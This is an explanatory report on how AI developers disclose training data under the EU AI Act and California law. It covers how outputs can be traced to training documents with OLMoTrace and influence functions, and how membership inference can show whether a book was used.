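She cannot use the AI Office's public complaints tool either. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate channel covers those articles, but only companies that build products on someone else's model can use it. People who work with a developer can send anonymous reports through a whistleblower tool.

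### Anthropic's answers for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July 2026, ten days before enforcement began. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model has an answer in nearly every box, but many are too general to be of much use.

Anthropic ticked the top bands for text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than a billion). These bands have no upper limit, so a corpus of 11 trillion tokens and one of 200 trillion would fall in the same band. Anthropic marked audio and video as not applicable, but it lists speech-to-text models among the generators of its synthetic data. Some of the text therefore presumably began as recordings, which Anthropic does not describe.

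Under public datasets, Anthropic names Common Crawl and refers to unnamed "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face. It does not give the version of Common Crawl. Anyone can look up which pages each version contains, so knowing the version would let website owners check whether their pages were in Anthropic's starting pool. They still wouldn't know whether those pages had passed filtering, which can discard the great majority of web pages, as it did for Olmo 3.

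Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. The form calls for the top tenth of the domains, but Anthropic lists kinds of site instead: technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and maths sites. It adds that the domains include .com, .org and .net addresses and sites from various countries. These descriptions are so broad that the owner of a particular site can learn almost nothing from them.

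Anthropic answered "Yes" to the question about commercial licences, which is all the form requires. The company describes the private datasets it obtained from other third parties as covering "diverse domains and content types". Part of the corpus came from "acquired physical texts", meaning printed material, which is notable given the lawsuits over books. The training data could also include users' chats and coding sessions, if the users sent feedback or otherwise allowed it, and data from Anthropic employees' use of internal models.

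Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as its measures against illegal content. That probably satisfies the form, which requires only a general description. But LAION could have written much the same about LAION-5B, and developers do not have to report which hash lists they used or how many matches they found.

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of the models that generated its synthetic data. Anthropic gives only types of model, although the form asks for names. Anthropic's answer about licences is clearer, because OpenAI ticked "Other".

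### The Dublin audit

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded most of the summaries it has found. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). The researchers turned the form into 242 metrics, of which 46 concern crawled data, 14 user data and 30 the document as a whole. The metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, meaning whether people could use the information to exercise their rights.

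In January 2026 researchers could find only five summaries, none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, they had found 39. The list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had grown to 80 summaries by 2 December. The lab identified another 46 models that it thought needed a summary but lacked one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, though companies had also released more models in the meantime.

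The lab had graded 64 of the 80. For usefulness, 11 received an A or a B of some kind, and 27 received a D or worse.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
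| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The best grades went mostly to small developers of open models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) recommends the Apertus summary as an example for others to follow, and argues that well-funded companies should be able to match what small teams have done. The comparison is a little unfair, since a small open project is likely to have fewer licensing deals and customer conversations to protect. But a company that already admits to using Common Crawl reveals little more by naming the version.

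The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August the lab found the summaries hard to locate. OpenAI's, for instance, was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Most developers named Common Crawl without specifying a version, and none listed the websites they had crawled. The lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and that Anthropic's summaries contain no information on the domains it scraped. Some wording was too vague to hold a company to, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

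These complaints are easy to check against the summaries. The grades are more debatable because they depend on one group's choice of metrics. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56 per cent for transparency and 49 per cent for usefulness. Yet the section on private datasets scores 100 per cent for usefulness, although Anthropic reveals almost nothing there. The lab had marked accessibility as not applicable, so it scored only how easy the answer was to understand. The section also has full marks for correctness, but the lab cannot have checked the answer against the facts because it had no access to Anthropic's data. Different metrics could move a summary up or down a grade, but they would be unlikely to lift Anthropic's to the level of Apertus.

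The lab's list of 46 models with missing summaries is even less certain, and the lab calls it preliminary. Of these models, 14 are Google's. A developer may publish one summary for several models if the content would be identical, and when it modifies an existing model it need only report the data it added. Some of the 46 may therefore not need their own summary. The lab was unsure about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had published a summary for the Luna version but not for Sol. If Sol were derived from Luna, OpenAI might not need to publish a separate summary, but the lab decided to treat such models as separate in future.

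The lab left models with the 2027 deadline out of its August count of missing summaries. It does grade older models whose developers have published summaries early, including Microsoft's Phi-4, whose summary received the worst grade. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so its summary was not due until August 2027.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Some of the requests concerned the security of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler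 leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the copyright requests went to developers that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. In TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, a Commission spokesman gives the same figure for both subjects together. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requests went to the developers with the worst records.

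If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine for failing to answer. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers matter because a developer's summary can be wrong even if it is complete and well written. The office has said it won't check individual works, but it can demand the documents behind a summary.

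In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests did not in themselves establish any violation. In early December the AI Accountability Lab said the office was still investigating whether companies had complied. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The formal requests may have prompted the later summaries, but the recipients are not publicly known.

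### Trade secrets and the California case

Developers object to detailed disclosure because they consider their choice of data a trade secret. Much of the data used to train large models is available to everyone, so a company's advantage lies partly in which sources it found, how much of each it used and how it cleaned them. The Commission accepted part of this argument. It asks for sizes only in broad bands and does not ask for the proportions in which developers combined their sources. It requires the least detail about licensed data, on the grounds that rightsholders already know about their own contracts.

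The fullest public statement of the developers' case comes from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, in a lawsuit against California. The state's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Many of them match the European form, including sources, sizes, licences, cleaning, collection dates and synthetic data. California also requires developers to state outright whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, but it does not require a list of web domains.

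Developers may struggle with the question about personal information even if they are willing to answer it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, examined leading developers for two years. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

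Enforcement is also weaker under California's law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state's attorney general has to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, and can choose not to.

xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law. A press report reposted on SoylentNews gives its argument that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were all trade secrets. Competitors who saw even the sizes could work out "what data xAI has and how much they lack". If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset, xAI argued, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too.

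In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that a training dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on generalities about the industry and had not shown what was special about its own data. He also rejected, for the time being, xAI's argument that the law violated its freedom of speech. In his view the law only required a company to give customers information about a product, which some could use, for example, to check whether a model had been trained on medical data before trusting its medical answers.

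The ruling decided only that xAI was unlikely to win on the case it had presented. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued in a brief opposing xAI, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should review laws of this kind less strictly when they help accurate information about products to circulate. The court heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and that they cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

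xAI has published summaries under the European law for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. The Dublin lab gave them middling grades, so either xAI could fill in the European form without revealing anything valuable, or it kept the valuable parts vague. Both possibilities weaken its claim that a public summary would be ruinous.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact mix of training data and for private datasets that nobody else knows about, and the European form doesn't require developers to disclose either. The case is weaker for a list of public websites, which any competitor can crawl, although the ranking would reveal something about a developer's priorities. If a rival bought the same dataset, as in xAI's example, the dataset's owner would gain a second customer.

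Advocates for rightsholders reply that a right is of little use to people who cannot tell whether anyone has infringed it. Blankvoort and colleagues make this point about publishers, who cannot verify that AI companies respect their wishes, and privacy regulators, who cannot assess whether a model was trained on sensitive data. The Commission gives the same reason for requiring the summaries. But a publisher who reads that Anthropic crawled "document sharing sites" still cannot tell whether her own site was among them. Her main option for keeping her work out of future models is to refuse crawlers in advance.

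### What opt-outs can and cannot do

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to do so. The summary's section on opt-outs covers these reservations. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to respect them.

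The most common way to object is through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. A crawler that respects it reads the file before fetching any pages. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each should avoid. For example, "User-agent: ClaudeBot" followed by the line "Disallow: /" means that Anthropic's crawler should not fetch any page on the site. Crawlers may fetch anything that the file does not disallow, so a site without a robots.txt file is open to all of them.

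A robots.txt file does not itself block crawlers. Passwords, paywalls and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) do put up a barrier, but they also inconvenience human readers. Anthropic states that ClaudeBot respects these barriers and that it follows robots.txt "where appropriate", but does not explain when following it would be inappropriate.

A site's owner has to know a crawler's name to disallow it individually, so the European form has a field for the name. The Dublin lab found in August that some developers, including Mistral, had not given one. The owner could instead disallow every crawler, but that would also disallow the search engines that bring readers to the site. Blocking Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot does not affect CCBot, which Common Crawl runs, and both companies train on Common Crawl's data.

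Robots.txt is also controlled by the site's operator, who may not be the author of the site's content. A photographer can disallow crawlers on her own site but not on the newspaper site that bought her picture or the forum where a fan reposted it. Some opt-outs apply to individual works, such as labels inside an image file, but copying can remove them. Blankvoort and colleagues mention that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, has become one of the places where copyright holders and AI developers are fighting over better ways to express these preferences.

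Chatbot users can opt out more directly, through an account setting, because the developer holds the data and knows whose it is. Even so, a user who clicks Anthropic's feedback button may be giving the company the conversation for training.

These opt-outs do not affect pages that have already been crawled, which stay in the developer's storage and in Common Crawl's archive. Before each training run, a developer could check its stored pages against the current robots.txt files and drop those whose owners have since objected. Anthropic's summary describes only what ClaudeBot does while crawling, so readers cannot tell whether the company makes this check.

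Developers have to publish the summaries by the day a model goes on the market, when training is already over. A website owner who first learned of ClaudeBot from the Opus 5 summary and then blocked it would have been too late to keep her pages out of Opus 5. She might also be too late for later models, if Anthropic reuses the pages it collected or trains those models on text that Opus 5 generated. Anthropic would have to retrain a model without her pages to remove them completely.

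## OLMoTrace and influence functions: tracing an output to training documents

A website owner cannot tell from Anthropic's summary whether her pages helped train Claude Opus 5. She can check this for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their whole training corpus. The institute also built OLMoTrace, which marks passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in that corpus. A match does not show that the document influenced the answer. To study influence, researchers often use influence functions, which estimate how a model would have behaved if a document had been absent from its training data.

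### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as it worked for OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training examples. Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the team indexed it in advance.

The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. For the tiny corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the list has six entries:

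1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

If a model writes "the cat slept", that text belongs alphabetically between entries 5 and 6. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of those two, so the software only has to check them. Entry 5 begins with "the cat", so that is the longest match. The software finds the right place in the list by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of entries.

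OLMoTrace deals with an answer in five steps:

1. From each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of words that exists somewhere in the corpus. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most unusual runs. To measure this, it multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens in the corpus, which gives a very small number for long runs and rare words. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
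3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It joins runs that overlap and combines passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The user's question and the model's answer together serve as the search query.

Liu and colleagues timed OLMoTrace's first three steps, which take the most work, on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. The three steps together took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks and no AI chips. OLMoTrace spends most of this time reading the disks, about 960 times for each token of the answer.

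OLMoTrace's ranking is less impressive than its speed. The team used GPT-4o as a judge after checking that it mostly agreed with a human expert. It rated the top document as relevant in 63 per cent of the conversations. In the rest, the document shared a phrase with the answer but covered a different or much broader subject.

### What a match shows

A match shows that the words were in the training data, and the user can open the document to see the context. In one of the OLMoTrace team's examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found pages with the same wording. The user can then judge whether those pages are reliable, which no developer's summary of its training data allows.

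A match does not show that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion or treating the documents as citations. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the user sees ten. The model may also have put the phrase together from facts and grammar it learned elsewhere. A matching page may even contradict the answer, since a page that debunks a myth usually repeats it.

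The matched words may also be the least important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model in several languages. Of the tokens that matched the corpus, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. Decisions are presumably short, which explains some of the difference, but a user trying to trace a decision to its source would have found almost no matches.

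The lack of a match proves little either, because changing a few words is enough to break one. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested OLMoTrace's method on computer code in which they had replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, much as a model adapts code to a user's project. The task was to find the original among 100,000 snippets. A search scored 100 if the original came first in the results, 50 if it came second, 33 if it came third, and so on. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace averaged 44. Their own system, which searches by embeddings and then compares short overlapping pieces of code, averaged 90. The comparison probably favors their system a little, because its scores seem to come from tests that altered only half of the fragments. OLMoTrace scored lower because each new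 name cuts a long match into short pieces, which many other snippets also contain.

Any developer that has kept its training data could build such a tool. One likely reason for reluctance, mentioned by Liu and colleagues, is that the tool makes copyrighted, private or offensive material in the data easier to find.

### Influence functions

Since retraining a large model without a given document costs too much, influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh, who later worked on OLMoTrace, and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. For a training document *d* and a test output *t*, the formula is:

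influence(*d*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

- *L*(*t*) is the test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the output in question. It is low if the model finds that output likely.
- ∇*L*(*t*) is the gradient of the test loss. It has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇*L*(*d*) is the same for the training document. It shows in which direction the document pulls the parameters.
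- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. In other words, it measures curvature. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a pull on the parameters into the distance they would move before training settled again. If the curvature is steep, they move only a little.
- The raised T means that the software multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

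The influence is the rate at which the test loss changes as the document gets more weight in training. Removing one document out of *n* reduces its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated change in loss is the influence multiplied by −1/*n*. If the estimated change is positive, the document was probably helping to lower the test loss.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, and three training documents, the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on each number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², so training settles on the mean, which is 4. The gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 9 is therefore ⅓ × 1 × (−5) = −1.67, which would move θ from 4 to 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

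The estimate is wrong because the formula assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same. If the 9 has weight *w*, the mean is (3 + 9*w*) / (2 + *w*). At full weight, reducing the weight lowers the mean at a rate of 1.67 per unit. The rate rises to 3.75 as the weight approaches zero, because the total weight shrinks. The formula divides the pull of −5 by the original three numbers instead of the two that remain.

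This error shrinks as the dataset grows and would be negligible for the mean of a billion numbers. A second error does not depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose the test output is 3. The test loss is ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the loss by 1.67, to −1.17, which is impossible for a squared error. Retraining without the 9 moves the parameter from 4 past 3 to 1.5, which raises the loss to ½(1.5 − 3)² = 1.125. The 9 was helping the model to predict 3, but the formula gives it a harmful score. The formula works best for small changes, and removing the 9 removes a third of the data.

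### From one parameter to billions

Influence functions are subject to further errors in large models. The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian is also far too big to calculate, with about 10²¹ entries for a model with 32 billion parameters, so researchers approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training document, which Liu and colleagues consider intractable for trillions of tokens.

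In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian as a set of much smaller matrices. To save time, they calculated gradients mainly for documents that a search for shared words had shortlisted. In larger models, the influential documents tended to share the output's theme rather than its wording, and some were in another language. One unexplained weakness was that a document's influence fell almost to zero if it gave the key phrases in the opposite order. Nobody could check the estimates' accuracy by retraining a model of that size. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the view that complex behaviour usually comes from the general character of whole datasets, and rarely from single examples.

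Attribution has since come to need less computation, at least for fine-tuning. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, notes that training already calculates a gradient for each example and then discards it. His software stores a compressed copy. This added 2.6 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune a model with a billion parameters, compared with 10.7 per cent for the best existing tool. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3 and 27 per cent. Accuracy is harder to establish. A proper check takes hundreds of retraining runs, which Nautival, who works alone, could do only on a very small model. There, his scores predicted the effects of retraining fairly well (a correlation of about 0.64). On a model with 160 million parameters, he could not distinguish the results of any method from noise. When he planted corrupted examples in the data, attribution was no better at finding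 them than simpler measures, such as the size of each example's gradient.

### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods do not assume that training has converged. They estimate how the parameters would have changed if a document had been left out of the update in which the model saw it, then carry that difference through every later update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested these estimates by leaving a document out of one update, repeating the rest of the run and measuring the change in test loss. They then scored how closely the estimated ranking of documents matched the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

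The largest avoidable error came from the training algorithm. Existing methods are designed for plain gradient descent, in which each update depends only on the current batch. Developers almost always use AdamW, which also takes account of earlier batches and adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, which agreed much better with the real effects:

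| Model and training | Learning rate | Existing method | Version for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error comes mainly from treating each update as a straight line, as in the example with the 9. It grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the number of updates that follow the document. Early documents are therefore the hardest to attribute. In the pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, more than 600,000 updates followed a document from the first day. Deng and colleagues tested only much shorter training runs, so the correlation of 0.84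 for GPT-2 is weak evidence of how well the method would work for the pretraining of a large model.

### Twelve methods, four families of answers

People who use attribution on large models have to choose a method they can't check by retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how much this choice matters by comparing 12 methods from four families. One family compares gradients, as influence functions do, another compares the model's internal states, a third uses embeddings from a separate model, and the fourth counts shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and had each method score 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

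In one test, they drew pairs of documents and checked whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75 per cent of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, accuracy passed 65 per cent only between word-counting and embedding methods. Gradient and embedding methods' rankings of all the documents were almost uncorrelated.

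Schoenegger and Roth then read the documents that different methods considered most similar. Word counting often picked examples that merely shared an instruction template. Gradient-based methods tended to pick examples with a similar kind of response, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers did not retrain their models without the top-ranked documents, so their results do not show which family of methods most accurately identifies the documents that influenced an output.

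### Removing the documents and retraining

Bouadi and colleagues also compared four methods on the same small model for tabular data. They deleted the 10% of training tasks that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. With influence functions, accuracy fell by 0.008 more than after random deletions. The extra fall was 0.002 with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, and 0.001 with TRAK, which uses compressed gradients. The fourth method ranked tasks by how closely their internal representations resembled the test data, and accuracy rose by 0.002 after its top tasks were deleted.

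The researchers also knew how each task had been made, so they could check whether each method picked tasks of a fitting type. For one kind of behaviour, the share of fitting tasks at the top of TracIn's ranking was 1.81 times their share in the data overall, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. TracIn's list looked more plausible, even though deleting the tasks it chose had less effect. A user who judges a method by whether its sources look right could easily prefer the worse one.

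The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model slightly towards a generated sentence and another slightly away from it, then looked for the training passages on which the two copies differed most. To test this method, they trained a GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for a generated sentence, and retrained. The model's loss on the sentence rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by three other methods, including BM25. But they tested only four sentences on a tiny model, and they were evaluating their own method.

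For a larger comparison, the team used a substitute that took less computation. They trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, BM25's top passage changed the probability by 159 per cent, against 134 per cent for the new method and 1.6 per cent for a random passage. On the books, BM25 did much worse than the new method. Its top 20 passages changed the probability by 104 per cent, against 471 per cent for the new method and 43 per cent for random ones. A word search can find the names and terms that come with facts, but an author's style is spread over many passages with few words in common. A tool that looks for matching words would therefore give little help to a novelist who thinks a model has learned her style.

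### Sources that share few words with the answer

The Wikipedia result suggests that attribution methods may do well on facts simply because the source and the answer use the same names. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test to prevent this. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, then continued training nine open-weight models on these articles. A model that correctly answered a question about these subjects could hardly have learned the answer anywhere else.

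The researchers then asked short questions whose answers were in the articles, and each method had to use the model's response to find the right article. To make this difficult, they disguised some questions with role-play, irrelevant text or substituted words. They also added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. A method that looked only for similar text would choose the decoys.

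The best of eleven text-search methods ranked the right article in its top ten 37.3 per cent of the time. Adding a signal from the model's internal states raised this to 42.3 per cent. The team's own ranking model reached 52.2 per cent after training on examples that included the decoys. Even the ranking model missed the source nearly half the time, despite having ten guesses and searching a few thousand articles rather than billions. It also needed training examples whose source was already known, and nobody has those for the pretraining data of an existing model.

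Mo and colleagues avoided the search by fine-tuning the model to label its answers with their source dataset. They gave each of five datasets a label and trained the model to add the right one whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. On new questions, the two models they tested gave the right label about 96 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed some questions to multiple choice, with single-letter answers, methods that compared the answer's text with the data failed, but the labels remained mostly correct.

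This works only if a developer adds the labels during training, and the task is easy with five quite different datasets. Mo and colleagues trained a separate small classifier to recognise the datasets, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time on the original questions. The labels may therefore show little more than that a question about medicine resembles the medical dataset, and they do not measure how much worse the answer would have been without that dataset.

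### Paying creators by attribution score

Jaron Lanier, one of the researchers behind the invented articles, has argued for years that people should be paid for the data that AI systems learn from, an idea he calls data dignity. If software could calculate how much each document contributed to an answer, a developer could divide part of its income accordingly. Unlike a flat fee or payment by the word, this would pay a writer whose work the model used constantly more than one whose work made no difference.

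Scores used to set payments would first need to measure contribution, and OLMoTrace's matches do not. In one of the team's examples, a model's Tolkien-style story contained the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool displayed a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Payment based on matching words would have gone to the fan who wrote it. It would also reward anyone who filled websites with common phrases.

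Influence scores come closer to the right question, but they are awkward to turn into money. In the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 9, where the model has to predict 3, a developer could divide the payment according to how much the loss rises on retraining without each number, or according to the influence estimate:

| Number | Rise in loss on retraining without it | Share of payment | Estimated rise in loss | Share if negative scores earn nothing |
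|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.625 | 55% | 1.00 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 32% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.625 | 13% | −1.67 | 0% |

The owner of the 9 loses everything because of an approximation. The estimates also add up to zero, because the gradients of all the documents cancel out once training has converged. If some scores are positive, others must be negative. There is therefore no natural total to divide, and the contract would have to define what a negative score means.

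Measuring a document's effect by retraining the model without it would give odd results for duplicates, even if the retraining were perfect. If two newspapers print the same agency report, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so each paper gets almost no credit, although the model depended on having one of them. Averaging a document's effect over every possible selection of the other documents would be fairer, but it takes even more retraining than removing documents one at a time.

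The choice of method may matter more than any of these flaws. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about influence. A developer in dispute with a publisher could run several methods and report the one that gave the publisher's articles the lowest scores. The publisher's lawyers, if they had access to the data, could report the one that gave the highest. Methods from different families barely agree, so each side could probably find a respectable published method that supports its case. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining several methods for a fuller picture, but the parties would then argue about how to weight them.

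The parties could reduce this risk by specifying the method in the contract before anyone saw the scores and having an outside body run it. That body would need access to the model and the training data, which closed developers do not share. Without an outside body, creators would have to trust the developer's scores for their income, much as they now have to trust its public summaries.

On present evidence, paying individual authors for individual answers would be close to arbitrary. Dividing money among a few large collections, such as a news archive, a music catalogue and a set of textbooks, is more realistic. A developer could train small models with and without each collection and measure the difference, which needs no influence estimate. The result might not carry over exactly to the large model, and a collection whose contents were available elsewhere would still score low. But the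 developer and the rights holders could agree on the test in advance and repeat it. Individual authors could receive a licence fee for inclusion in the training data, which requires only a reliable record of what the developer used.

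## Books in language models: showing from outside that a work was used

A licence fee for inclusion in the training data requires a reliable record of what the data contains, and a novelist has no such record for ChatGPT or Claude. The European AI Office will not check individual works for her, and OLMoTrace covers only models whose training data is public. She can still test the model itself, by measuring whether it predicts her book unusually well or by trying to extract the text. If neither gives her enough evidence, she can sue and ask for the developer's files.

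### Membership inference

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so a low loss on a text is a hint that the model trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) turned this into a general test for models that sort records into categories. They trained a second model to recognise how a target model behaves on records from its own training set, and tried this on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

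A low loss is not enough by itself. A cookbook full of stock phrases is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, and an experimental novel may stay hard to predict after training. The tester therefore has to estimate what the loss would have been without the text. The strongest methods do this by training reference models, some with the text and some without it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, then calculates:

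score = P(observed loss | trained with the text) / P(observed loss | trained without it)

Suppose that reference models trained without a chapter have an average loss of 3.0 on it, that those trained with it average 2.9, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.85 for the model under test is then 2.7 times as likely if that model trained on the chapter as if it did not.

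The tester still needs a threshold for accusing a model. If she accuses every model with a loss below 2.85, she will wrongly accuse 7 per cent of the models that never saw the chapter. To reduce this to 1 per cent, she has to lower the threshold to 2.77, and then she catches only 9 per cent of the models that did see it. The losses of the two groups overlap too much for her to catch a large share of the models that saw the chapter while making few false accusations.

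### What the tests achieve on language models

Many early results overstated how well attacks could detect whether a text was in a language model's training data. Researchers used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members (texts in the training data) and pages from after 2023 as non-members. The newer pages mention newer events, so a program can separate the two groups without consulting the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which simple classifiers that don't consult the model beat the published attacks on several benchmarks.

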